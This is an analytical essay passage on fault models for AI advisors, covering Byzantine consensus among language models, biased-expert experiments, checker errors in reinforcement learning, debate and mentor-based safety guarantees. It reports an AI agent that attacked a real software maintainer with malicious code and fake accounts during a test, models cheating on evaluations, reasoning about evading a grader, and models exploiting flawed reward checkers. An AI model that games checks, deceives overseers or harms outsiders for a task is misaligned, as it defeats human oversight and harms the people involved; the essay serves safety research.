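Gorbett and colleagues also offer a way to find some shared errors without knowing the correct answers. The method is to ask both models about a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If both models accept both claims, they have made the same mistake. This misses cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one.

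Finding those requires a check that doesn't depend on a model's opinion. Khaitan and colleagues used a program to verify every proof. ChatGPT's overconfidence wasted their computing time on 78 unsolved problems, but it couldn't get a wrong proof accepted. Two further answers passed the program but didn't count, because the researchers' versions of the questions had left out a condition and the model had solved the easier problem that remained.

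## Which fault model fits deliberately misaligned AI systems

A proof checker rejects a wrong proof whether the error came from overconfidence or deception. Most advice has no such checker, so the decision-maker needs to know what errors to expect from a misaligned AI system, one whose aims conflict with those of the people who rely on it.

The main reason to use the adversarial model for a deliberately misaligned AI system is that the system can choose which questions to answer wrongly. An overconfident model errs where it lacks knowledge, and a developer can find those gaps with test questions. A misaligned system pursuing a particular outcome can answer every test question correctly, then deliberately answer wrongly on the one question that decides the outcome.

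Under the Byzantine fault model, which assumes that a faulty component can do anything, a designer doesn't have to list the ways a deliberately misaligned system might fail and guard against each. Nobody can show that such a list is complete, and a system that searches for gaps is likely to find the one the designer missed. Thambidurai and Park published a proof of their algorithm but missed a flaw in it, and no opponent was searching for that flaw. Lists also go out of date, because a more capable system has more options.

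### What a real system may lack

The worst-case adversary knows the right answers, the questions still to come and the decision-maker's method. A real misaligned system may be wrong about all three, which would reduce the harm it could do by lying.

Misaligned systems can also fail to coordinate. If two systems can't communicate, each has to arrive at the same plan separately, although copies of one model may well do so. A system that lies also risks being caught, and its developer may then retrain or replace it. It has no reason to lie where its aims agree with the user's, so an AI advisor that favours one drug company can still be trusted about the weather.

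The worst-case model leaves out these limits, so a decision-maker who adopts it discards useful advice. The amount lost depends on how far the advisor's aims conflict with the decision-maker's, and economists have worked out this relationship for a simple case.

### The biased expert

Crawford and Sobel (1982) modeled an expert who knows the facts, wants something slightly different from what the listener wants, and can say anything without penalty. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) applies the model to AI systems. The true state ω is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The listener wants to choose ω, the expert wants the listener to choose ω + b, and each one's loss is the squared distance between the listener's choice and their own ideal.

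Suppose a consultant who sells sprinklers knows how many a building needs, from 0 to 100, and wants the owner to buy 12 more than that (b = 0.12). If the owner believed any number, the consultant would add 12. An owner who expected this would subtract 12, so the consultant would add 24, and so on. Exact figures can't stay believable, but a vague answer can:

1. The consultant says only "fewer than 26" or "26 or more".
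2. The owner buys the middle of the range, which is 13 or 63.
3. If the building needs exactly 26, the consultant wants to sell 38. That is midway between 13 and 63, so either answer is equally good for the consultant.
4. If the building needs fewer, the consultant prefers to sell 13. If it needs more, the consultant prefers to sell 63. In both cases the true answer is also the profitable one.

Each range is 4b longer than the one below it, and the maximum number of ranges is the largest N for which 2bN(N − 1) < 1. A bias of 0.01 allows seven ranges. A bias of 0.25 or more allows only one, so the expert's advice conveys no information.

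The consultant's two-range advice reduces the owner's expected squared error by 58% compared with no advice. An owner who treated the consultant as a worst-case adversary would lose that reduction. But the calculation requires the owner to know b, the size of the conflict, which nobody knows for an AI system whose aims are hidden.

### A benchmark of biased advice

Hasani Balyani and colleagues had language models play the expert. They gave each model the state, its own bias and the payoff rule, and it wrote a short message. The preregistered design had four models, five levels of bias, three versions of the instructions and 200 states for each combination, for a total of 12,000 messages. The researchers later added four reasoning models and two more versions of the instructions, which brought the total to 39,569 messages.

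The table compares the models' advice with the most informative advice that theory allows. A score of 1 means the message fully reveals the state, and 0 means it reveals nothing. The averages exclude Llama 3.3 70B because it broke the required format too often.

| Bias | Ranges in theory | Information in theory | Information from the models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.53 | 0.96 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.33 | 0.91 |
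| 0.08 | 3 | 0.22 | 0.85 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

The models typically reported the state plus their bias, like a consultant who says 52 when the building needs 40. Their reports were almost the same whether the instructions stressed honesty or the model's own payoff. These reports aren't honest, because each model reported something other than the state it was given, but a listener who has seen enough past cases can subtract the bias. Even a listener who took the reports at face value would have an average squared error of about 0.014, compared with 0.035 for the two-range advice.

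The researchers corrected one of their measurements. In the added versions of the instructions, they told the models how many ranges to use. Their program read only the first number in each message, so it put "Interval 7" and "The state is in [0.51, 0.74]" on the same scale, as 7 and 0.51. At the lowest bias, GPT-5.5 stated the exact theoretical ranges in 80% of its messages, yet the program classed it as using only two. The corrected program reads each format separately. The researchers also added a simpler check of whether a stated range is one of the correct ones. When told the right number of ranges, the reasoning models gave a correct one in 20–99% of messages, depending on the model and the bias. The other four models did so in at most 0.5%.

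So some models can produce the strategic answer but don't use it unprompted. That is weak evidence of good character, because the strategic answer would have increased their losses. The listener was a program that had learned to undo the offset. With that listener, a model with a bias of 0.12 loses about 0.014 by stating the state plus its bias and 0.050 by using the two ranges. Hasani Balyani and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't show what the models would do when being vague would reduce their losses. The experimenters also assigned the bias and knew its size. If a system acquired its bias in training, listeners might have no past cases from which to learn the offset.

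### Lying only when it is safe

Another intermediate model is an advisor who lies only when unlikely to be caught. Suppose a successful lie gains g, getting caught costs c, and the chance of getting caught is q. Lying pays if (1 − q)g > qc, which is the same as

q < g / (g + c).

If an AI system would lose nine times as much by being caught in a lie as it would gain by getting away with it, checking a random 10% of its answers removes the incentive to lie, provided that every lie in the checked answers is detected. If the gain is nine times the loss, the chance of detection has to reach 90%. Spot checks can therefore deter routine cheating but do much less against a single decisive lie.

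This advisor behaves best when detection seems likely, so tests will overstate its honesty. It also has to estimate q, the risk of detection, correctly, because if it underestimates q, it will lie too often and be caught.

There is some evidence of such conduct. IST's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* describes a training episode in which the model reasoned about avoiding detection by the grader. Anthropic reports that nearly all the severe incidents involved earlier internal versions of that model. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue from the evaluation group METR, lists 44 cases of AI agents clearly acting against their users' intentions, 25 of which combine overreach with deception. The catalogue includes only misconduct that somebody noticed, so that proportion doesn't measure how often agents deceive.

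### Misaligned models as Byzantine generals

If one model can't be trusted, a decision-maker might ask several and require them to agree. In *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety*, deVadoss and Artzt (2025) propose running 3f + 1 AI modules in parallel to tolerate f that misbehave in any way. With four modules, the system acts only when three agree. They reject less demanding methods that assume modules fail only by stopping, because an AI module may give actively misleading output. They recommend using modules with different designs, training data and vendors so that one flaw doesn't affect them all.

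The 3f + 1 count assumes that every module outside the faulty f does its job. Suppose instead that each sound module is independently right on 90% of yes-or-no questions, and the system needs three matching answers:

| Modules | Right answer | No decision | Wrong answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Four sound | 94.8% | 4.9% | 0.4% |
| Three sound, one that always votes for the wrong answer | 72.9% | 24.3% | 2.8% |

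The traitor does most of its damage by blocking decisions. These figures are also optimistic because models from different companies tend to make the same mistakes.

In one of deVadoss and Artzt's examples, four of a self-driving car's five modules identify an object as a plastic bag, and the fifth identifies it as a person and votes to brake. The car drives on, which is right because the object is a bag. If it were a person, the same vote would overrule the only module that was right. When one kind of error is much worse than the other, a single warning should be enough to stop the car, although a faulty module could then stop it at any time.

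### Agreement among language models

Two sets of experiments in 2026 tested whether language models can reach agreement. Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, had groups of 4, 8 or 16 agents exchange proposals until they settled on a number from 0 to 50. The agents could agree on any number that one of them had started with, and they had no preference among those numbers.

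In 600 runs with no faulty agent, only 41.6% ended in valid agreement. Of the two small models, Qwen3-14B succeeded in 67.4% of its runs and the smaller Qwen3-8B in 15.8%. Larger groups did worse. Warning the agents about possible traitors when there were none lowered Qwen3-14B's success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%.

Adding faulty agents to eight sound ones made agreement even less common. The groups mostly ran out of time and rarely settled on a bad value. The faulty agents had this effect even though they had less freedom than truly Byzantine agents, since they had to send everyone the same message and couldn't pose as anyone else.

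Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, found similar failures with Llama 3.2 3B, an even smaller model, in groups large enough to satisfy the 3f + 1 condition. They then added a classical filter, which removes the highest and lowest proposals before each sound agent sees the rest. In one test, 15 sound agents worked with up to four faulty ones, and the filter removed six proposals from each end. Each figure comes from ten runs:

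| Faulty agents | Agreement without the filter | Agreement with the filter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 60% | 100% |
| 2 | 30% | 100% |
| 4 | 20% | 100% |

The theorem guarantees that a suitable procedure exists. Sound computers follow it exactly, but a language model told to "propose a value that helps reach consensus" may not. The first row is the clearest evidence of this, because even with no traitor to remove, the filter helped by making up for the sound agents' unreliability.

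The filter also kept working in tests with more faulty agents than the bound allows. Anand and Pappas explain that the bound assumes the strongest possible adversary. Their adversary pushed towards extreme values, which the filter removes, and a subtler one might have succeeded. Both studies used small models, so their failure rates are weak evidence about leading models.

Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, tested agents on questions with known answers. They count both adversarial agents and honest but incapable ones as Byzantine, because the other agents can't tell them apart. Each group had four strong agents, two weak ones and one adversary that claimed complete confidence in its answers. Under an earlier method that relies on self-reported confidence, the strong agents' accuracy on 30 common-sense questions fell from 85% to 17% when every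 agent could talk to every other. When each agent instead scored its colleagues' answers itself and discarded the worst, accuracy fell from 83% to 82% on the common-sense questions and from 81% to 78% on mathematics problems. The new method limited the adversary's damage but didn't make the strong agents more accurate.

### An attack during a test

The adversaries in these experiments were models that researchers had told to misbehave. The most closely studied case of misbehaviour that nobody asked for comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). In July 2026, AISI ran a hacking challenge 122 times across several models, with internet access on and some safety filters off. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of those runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes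 such action to its model Claude Mythos 5 in nine of 43 runs. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) says no real-world harm resulted.

During the attack, Mythos 5 described the maintainer as a simulated character. In August, AISI's researchers did not yet know when the agent had understood that its actions were real, as Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, describe how AISI investigated this by replaying the incident in a simulation:

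1. They stopped the record just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code.
2. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work, adding up to 16 pieces of information that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test.
3. They let the model continue, and separately asked it whether an attack would harm a real person and whether it was within the rules.

After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would be harmful and out of bounds. But it attacked or prepared to attack in every run, even with all 16 additions. When the summary also said not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

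Five other models often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm a real person. The result depends partly on how the question was worded. When models were asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear for three models, including Mythos 5.

AISI then built 100 simulated scenarios to see how common such attacks were. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8%, and the other five models in 0% to 7%. GPT-6 Astra's figure is hard to interpret because in 89% of its runs it stated that the results it was seeing were fabricated. GPT-5.5 never attempted delivery, but the main reasons it gave were practical obstacles, so its low rate doesn't necessarily reflect restraint.

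### Adversary, systematic error or learned habit

From the maintainer's side, Mythos 5 was an adversary, because it lied to get a result the maintainer would have refused. Its fake accounts also broke the assumption behind every head count of advisors that one faulty advisor gets one vote. A system with five accounts can use up a tolerance of f = 5 by itself.

From AISI's perspective, the conduct looks more like systematic error, because it recurred whenever the researchers recreated the situation. Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 kinds of invalid argument that models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real, all supporting the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. They call this "motivated reasoning" and think it served the assigned task, though they say that is difficult to establish.

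Such an error may come from a learned habit. If training rewards finished tasks, it may favour reasoning that reaches whatever conclusion allows the task to continue. Järviniemi and colleagues propose this explanation but call their evidence indirect, since they lack details of the training. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) likewise attributes this and similar incidents to two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task.

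The gap between what the model said and what it did matters more to a decision-maker than how the fault is labeled. Mythos 5 gave good advice about the attack when asked, so it would have passed a test made up only of questions.

### Cheating rates

Cheating in tests is less dramatic but much more common. AISI defines cheating as any action that breaks the rules or goes outside the task to reach a goal by a shortcut. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that it occurred in all of the institute's capability evaluations. Constantin gives cheating rates from 475 cybersecurity runs per model, including 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4% for GPT-5.5 and 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7. CyberScoop reports that cheating was unrelated to a model's capability and that the researchers blame training methods. When a user challenged them, models called the rule-breaking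 wrong less than half the time.

Cheating that depends on training rather than capability looks more like a learned habit than the work of a cautious adversary, which would be unlikely to let testers catch it in about one run in ten. The models tend not to admit cheating. They could be concealing it, or they may not classify what they did as cheating.

Low rates are harder to interpret, because a model that has no habit of cheating and one that cheats only when it expects not to be caught would both score close to zero. Newer Claude models attacked less often in AISI's scenarios, but they also suspected more often that someone was testing their alignment. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or this suspicion explains the lower attack rate.

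### What is supported and what is precaution

The evidence supports several parts of the adversarial model. Misconduct depends heavily on the situation, so an average error rate predicts it poorly. Mythos 5 acted against outsiders in 21% of its runs on one challenge, but a search of about 481 million records, described in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), found only four comparable incidents. All four came from tests in which a configuration error had connected the model to the internet, and most of the other records probably offered no such opportunity. AI systems also deceive outsiders and sometimes try to avoid detection.

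Some evidence also supports assuming that misaligned AI systems can coordinate. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, one Mythos 5 agent left other agents on the same test written instructions for working together. This is a single case, and the small models in the agreement experiments often couldn't agree on a number. But it is enough to make independent failure a poor assumption for copies of one model.

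There is much less evidence that AI systems have a lasting hidden aim, or that they place errors where they most harm the decision-maker. In the best-studied incident, the harm came from pursuing the assigned task. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, looked for research sabotage by four frontier models and confirmed none. Assuming that an AI system fully knows the questions and the decision-maker's method, and can act without limits, is also a safety precaution.

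Testing can't fully remove the need for these precautions, because an adversary that avoids detection would pass many of the tests. The precautions are justified where one wrong answer could do irreversible damage. For routine advice from current AI systems, systematic error with shared causes is the better fault model, and it lets the decision-maker keep using advisors whose biases are known.

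## Why guarantees proved under one fault model mislead under another

Many guarantees about relying on advice assume that errors are random. One of these concerns reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a method for training AI models to reason. A developer gives a model thousands of problems, a program marks each answer right or wrong, and the training algorithm makes the model more likely to produce answers like the ones marked right. The marking program, or checker, is the advisor, and the training algorithm is the decision-maker.

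### Training on a checker that errs at random

A checker can reject a right answer, such as "0.5" when the answer key has "1/2", or accept a wrong one, such as a program that fails on inputs the tests don't cover. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of such errors and explains why random ones do limited damage. Suppose a checker accepts a share TPR of the right answers (the true-positive rate) and a share FPR of the wrong ones (the false-positive rate).

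1. A right answer earns an average reward of TPR, and a wrong one earns FPR.
2. The usual algorithms have the model answer each question several times and compare each reward with the average for that question. Only the gap between the two average rewards therefore affects what the model learns.
3. That gap is J = TPR − FPR.

J is the share of right answers a checker accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts. A perfect checker has J = 1, and one that rejects 30% of right answers and accepts 20% of wrong ones has J = 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5. Rad and colleagues, whose analysis Gupta and Joshi summarise, predict that the model learns at a speed proportional to J when J is positive, makes no progress when J is zero, and gets worse when J is negative. On this prediction, a model can learn from a poor checker if the checker accepts right answers at a higher rate than wrong ones. Random label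 noise works similarly, shrinking the gaps between rules without changing their order.

Experimental results mostly fit this rule. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, researchers flipped the rewards for 40% of questions, which gives J = 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 5% to 72% on a mathematics test, compared with 76% when no rewards were flipped. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of rewards were flipped, although J was 0.4. Slower learning also means a lower final score if training stops after a fixed time.

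### Planted errors

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a checker's errors are systematic. They trained two models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Each model trained for 500 rounds, with 64 sums per round and four answers to each sum. A program can check such sums perfectly, so the researchers could add exactly the mistakes they wanted to study.

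| Mistakes added to the checker | Qwen3-1.7B, sums right | OLMo3-7B, sums right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers, at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of right answers, at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers that contain a certain formatting mark | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts wrong answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
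| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Before training, the models got 20.6% and 16.2% of answers right. Random mistakes and systematic false rejections both delayed learning. A model that loses reward for using a formatting mark can stop using it, and the checker then grades its answers correctly. Systematic false acceptances instead reward the model for triggering them more often. Once nearly every answer earns a reward, the rewards no longer distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

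The "Certainly" and "python" checkers follow the same kind of rule, but the "Certainly" run levelled off while the "python" run collapsed, because the models learned different behaviours along with each word. Under the "Certainly" rule, a model opened with "Certainly!" and then did the sum as before, mostly correctly. Under the "python" rule, it wrote something like a computer program and then made up the program's output. In one example, the model answered −33.0534 when the right answer was 79.637.

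Egashira and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 51 different three-word phrases as triggers. Phrases did the most damage when they were already common in the untrained model's answers and tended to appear in wrong ones. "Reason step by" and "let me verify" were about equally associated with wrong answers, but the untrained model used the first in 12.8% of its answers and the second in 5.9%. Rewarding "reason step by" led the model to repeat its instructions over and over, and its accuracy fell to 2%. Rewarding "let me verify" did almost no harm, with accuracy reaching 89%, because the phrase became rarer as the model learned to add correctly.

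The checker's error rate at the start of training predicted none of this. The "python" checker accepted every right answer and very few wrong ones at first, so J was close to 1, yet training collapsed. Another checker rejected every right answer written in English, which at first was nearly all of them, so J was close to 0, but this only delayed training. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to use repetitive English words that fooled the language detector. In a further test, the checker that accepted near misses was changed to accept them on only one side of the right answer. This removed some of its errors but made the final result worse, apparently because the model learned to aim too high or too low.

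Some randomness in a systematic error can make it harmless. When the "python" rule worked only half the time, the models didn't learn to exploit it, because a right answer earned a reward every time. Using the perfect checker in one round out of ten was enough to turn a plateau into a delay, but preventing the collapse required using it every second round.

### Errors nobody planted

Those errors were artificial and the task was simple. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) studied errors that already existed in a widely used set of programming tasks. Each task comes with about three tests, and a later project added roughly a hundred more per task. Zhang trained one copy of a small model on the original tests and another on the added ones, and repeated this with five random seeds. Zhang fixed the main analyses before collecting the data.

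The weak tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 percentage points, but on new tasks the two copies differed by only 0.2 points, and the analysis ruled out a gap of more than about 0.75 points. Zhang examined all 2,821 wrongly rewarded programs and found real bugs in about 48% of them. But the model made these mistakes no more often as training went on, and untrained models made the same ones. Two other small models gave similar results. The study covers only models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and fairly short training runs, so larger models might still learn to exploit such tests.

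Other natural errors have done as much damage as the planted ones. Gupta and Joshi describe a training run in which the checker, a language model, wrongly accepted certain opening phrases as good reasoning. By the end, 94% of the trained model's answers had become "Thought Process:". With another language model as checker, five of ten runs on mathematics collapsed, mostly because the trained model learned to submit empty answers.

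They conclude that the harm depends less on how often a checker errs than on whether the model can find and reproduce the error. This probably explains Zhang's result too. A wrong program that passes three weak tests doesn't help the model on the next task, whereas an opening phrase that makes the checker accept a wrong answer works on every question. The evidence is narrow, since 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family.

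Remedies for random error can fail against systematic error. A developer who knows how often a checker errs can use a formula to correct the training signal for random mistakes. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, this correction failed when the wrong answers in the answer key came from the model's own typical mistakes, even though the researchers supplied the true error rates.

### How an honest bias comes to act like an adversary

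The same thing happens with human advisors. Suppose a rater misjudges 1% of responses, all of them bad, and scores each of them above every good one. A program writes several responses and keeps the highest-scoring one.

| Responses written | Chance that the program keeps a misjudged one |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 500 | 99% |

The chance is 1 − 0.99^N for N responses. The rater is honest and has the same bias throughout, but the person who relies on the 500-response program gets an answer about as bad as one an adversary would have chosen. An adversary in a proof knows where errors do most harm, but a search can find such an answer just by trying many responses and keeping the one that scores best. The danger of a bias therefore depends partly on the decision-maker, and the same rater can be useful for comparing two drafts but dangerous for a long training run.

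A random error could also give a bad response the top score, but a second rating would usually reveal the mistake. A model trained on the ratings can't learn to reproduce random errors either, because they have no feature in common.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) shows when this kind of search makes a model worse. The paper's checker accepts all right answers and some wrong ones, and training raises the share of answers it accepts. Suppose acceptance rises from 50% to 60% of answers while the share of accepted answers that are wrong rises from 10% to 30%. The reward goes up, but right answers fall from 45% to 42% of all answers. Right answers decline whenever the growing share of errors among accepted answers outweighs the gain from higher acceptance. This shift towards accepted errors can also reinforce itself, because the errors influence training more as they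 become more common.

They also prove that no one can detect the problem from the training record if it contains no information about correctness beyond the checker's verdicts. The checker accepts the same answers whether or not they are right, so the record looks the same in both cases, however large it is. In practice people can often bring in outside knowledge, and anyone who saw a page of answers reading "Thought Process:" would notice something wrong. Moya and colleagues propose collecting that knowledge deliberately, by having someone determine whether a sample of the accepted answers is correct. In their experiment with a language model, reward rose while correctness fell, and a correction based on such audits reversed the decline.

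### Research that passes review

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) apply this reasoning to a plan to have AI agents do much of the research on making later AI systems safe. They assume that the agents are not secretly working against their developers, but worry that much of this research calls for judgements that people systematically get wrong, such as how much a test on a small model shows about a larger one.

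Agents trained for human approval learn to avoid the mistakes that reviewers catch. An agent might make 100 kinds of mistake, 90 of which reviewers notice. If training removes those 90, the agent makes far fewer mistakes, but reviewers miss every one that is left, so their earlier 90% catch rate no longer applies. In other fields, repeated trials might expose the remaining errors, but in AI safety, a mistaken assessment could lead to the release of a dangerous system before anyone discovers the mistake.

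Shared errors make the final assessment even harder. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each present evidence that the next system is safe. If all ten rely on the same mistaken theory of how AI models behave, together they provide little more evidence than one paper would.

The argument is plausible, but most of it is still a prediction. People caught the current misconduct that the paper cites, such as models cheating on impossible coding tasks. Nobody has shown that AI research that has passed review contains more errors than comparable human research.

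### The argument from label noise

Neural networks can tolerate a lot of error in their training data, which suggests that biased ratings might do little harm. A network can learn to recognise handwritten digits even when each correctly labelled picture comes with 20 extra copies that carry random labels, which makes about 86% of the labels wrong. A random label is right one time in ten, so each picture has on average three correct labels and two of each wrong digit. The network learns the correct label because it is still the most common.

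This works because the errors are spread evenly over nine wrong answers. Suppose instead that every "1" is labelled "7" and all other labels are correct, so that only 10% of labels are wrong. The network will then call every "1" a "7", although the data contain far fewer errors than before. In *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution*, Oyen, Kucer and colleagues note that claims of robustness typically assume that errors don't depend on an example's features once its true category is known. They show that the distribution of errors matters as well as their number.

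People's errors tend to cluster. Lim, Larson and Leach report in *Robust Testing for Deep Learning using Human Label Noise* that human labelling errors often hurt a network more than artificial ones. In their set of small photographs, the troublesome errors could fall in tight groups of similar images.

A labelling bias can also do more damage when training on rewards than when sorting pictures. If the bias affects 10% of ordinary pictures, it lowers a network's accuracy by about 10 percentage points, because only 10% of the pictures the network sorts are of the mislabelled kind. A model trained to earn high ratings produces its own answers, so it can every time produce the kind that raters misjudge.

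The better argument for optimism is that real training searches only part of the space of possible answers. Developers start from a model that already imitates human writing, and often penalise it for straying too far from that starting point. Egashira and colleagues found some support for this in a third model, which had already been trained to follow instructions. It never wrote "python" during training, so the planted error did it no harm. But it fared worse than the others with some of the near-miss rules, because it could already produce answers that were nearly right. Limiting the search therefore protects a model only from errors outside the part that training searches.

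### A small error rate, measured on which questions?

Even without any search, an error rate measured on one kind of question applies only to that kind. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) examines this problem for debate, a proposed way to supervise AI systems on questions too hard for a person to judge directly. One AI system, Alice, argues that a statement is true, and another, Bob, tries to refute it. They break their dispute into small questions that a person can answer, and the person's answers decide who wins.

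Nobody expects the person to be always right, or to err only at random. Irving proposes a weaker assumption, which is that the person is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions drawn from some distribution μ, in unknown places. There are two obvious choices for μ:

- The natural distribution consists of the questions that people ordinarily get.
- The induced distribution consists of the questions that trained debaters actually put to them.

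Debaters might learn to ask strange questions that rarely come up elsewhere, and people could get nearly all of these wrong even if they make few mistakes on natural questions. If a person's error rate on natural questions is ε, and debate makes no question more than k times as common as it naturally is, then their error rate in debates is at most kε. A person who is wrong on 1% of natural questions could therefore be wrong on up to 5% of debate questions when k is 5, and on all of them when k is 100.

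Irving suggests fixing this by treating the unknown errors as adversarial. Bob may choose a set of questions that makes up at most a fraction ε of μ and rewrite the person's answer to any question in that set. If both debaters are ideal players, Alice can win only with an argument that survives whatever Bob rewrites. Such an argument also survives the person's real mistakes, wherever they are, as long as they stay within the fraction ε.

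Bob's set could be far too large to write down. The proposal therefore freezes a copy of Bob, called Cliff, before the debate and asks Cliff about each question as it comes up. A tester draws sample questions from μ to check that Cliff doesn't claim too many of them. Cliff would have to work out much of the debate in advance, and Irving doesn't resolve that difficulty.

In a comment on Irving's post, Wei Dai asked how anyone could choose ε, since many of the relevant questions have no known right answers to compare with a person's. Wei Dai also gave the analogy of a debate about whether a particular program ever stops running, with an oracle that can answer such questions about any program. The oracle's answers that bear on this one program are a tiny fraction of all its answers, so Bob can rewrite every one of them. Alice then wins only if she can prove her case without the oracle.

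Irving gave two answers to the question about ε. If μ is known, developers can estimate how often people are wrong by using teams of experts with more time, who can sometimes produce better answers. If that isn't possible, developers could raise ε until the debates stop producing useful work, then lower it a little. Irving admitted that this second method "isn't amazing", because it sets ε by what is practical rather than what is safe.

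The reply did not address the analogy, but I think the analogy points to a real dilemma. If μ is the natural distribution, the assumption about people is easier to believe, but Bob may be able to rewrite everything that matters in a given debate. If μ is the induced distribution, Bob has much less power, but people may be wrong on far more than a fraction ε of the strange questions it contains. Raising ε increases the assumption's coverage (the probability that it holds) but leaves Alice with fewer arguments that can win.

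### What mentor guarantees require of the mentor

An agent that learns by asking a mentor also depends on how the mentor can fail. The guarantee in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* requires the mentor to follow a fixed policy from a known class that is simple enough to learn. The agent's payoff at each step is its chance of avoiding disaster then, and the guarantee compares the product of these payoffs, which is the agent's chance of surviving the whole run, with the mentor's.

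Matching the mentor is worth little if the mentor is not very safe. A mentor who avoids disaster 99.99% of the time on each step has a 37% chance of avoiding it for 10,000 steps, and less than a 0.005% chance for 100,000. By then even a reckless agent does almost as well as the mentor, so the guarantee rules out almost nothing. The paper acknowledges this and says that a high-stakes application should perhaps not go ahead without an almost perfectly safe mentor.

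The proof follows the agent's procedure. At each step, the agent uses the policies that fit the mentor's past answers to propose an action. It then looks for a similar earlier situation in which the mentor took that action. If it finds one, it takes the action, and otherwise it asks the mentor.

1. The proposals come to match what the mentor would do, so the agent rarely acts differently from the mentor.
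2. When it does act differently, it is copying what the mentor did in a similar situation. The paper assumes that this costs at most L × d, where d measures how different the two situations are and L is a constant.
3. The total loss is therefore at most the number of such mistakes multiplied by the highest cost of one.

In the simplest case, a single number describes each situation. If we ignore constants and logarithmic factors, the agent makes about 100 mistakes over a million steps. Each causes a loss of at most 0.01%, for a total of at most about 1%.

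These steps all remain valid when the mentor is biased, so the theorem still holds. For example, if a doctor who supervises an AI system always overlooks the same drug interaction, the system learns to overlook it too.

Corrupted answers, however, break the second step. If someone tampers with a single answer, the agent's records contain an action that the mentor would never have taken. When the agent later considers that action in a similar situation, it finds the false precedent and doesn't ask. The limit of L × d no longer applies, so one mistake could lose everything, whereas the proof limited the loss from all mistakes together to 1%. A careless slip by an honest mentor can have the same effect. Random errors therefore aren't always milder than corruption, because an agent that seeks a second answer only in unfamiliar situations doesn't average them out.

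Plaut and colleagues extend the guarantee to agents that must also earn a high reward. They prove that any algorithm guaranteed to avoid disaster in this way also earns nearly what the mentor would, so the extension depends on the same step. In their example, one of two actions leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent can't find out which is which by trying one. If the mentor answers that question wrongly, later answers are of no use even if they are all correct.

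### A mentor who sets precedents

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, use a different safeguard. Their agent ranks many theories of how the world works by probability, keeps the top ones until they cover a fraction β of its belief, and picks the plan with the best worst-case outcome across those theories. Sometimes it hands the decision to a mentor instead, and it always does so if every plan could end in zero reward.

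The mentor's policy only has to be one of those the agent considers possible, and it needn't be good. The agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and can do better. In one example, heads earns a reward of 1 and tails earns ½. The mentor chooses by tossing a fair coin, and the agent learns to choose heads more than half the time. It can do this because it observes its rewards, which the agent in *Avoiding Catastrophe* never does. The rewards must then be accurate, so the designer has to trust them as another advisor.

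The main safety result is about events that have never happened. For any such event within a given level of complexity, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably not be the one to cause it first, even if its designers never thought of the event. The proof uses one special theory:

1. This theory agrees with the truth until the event happens, and then predicts zero reward forever.
2. As long as the event has not happened, both make the same predictions, so no observation can count against the special theory.
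3. If β is high enough, the agent therefore keeps the special theory on its list.
4. Any plan that causes the event is worth nothing under that theory, so the agent chooses another plan or hands over to the mentor.

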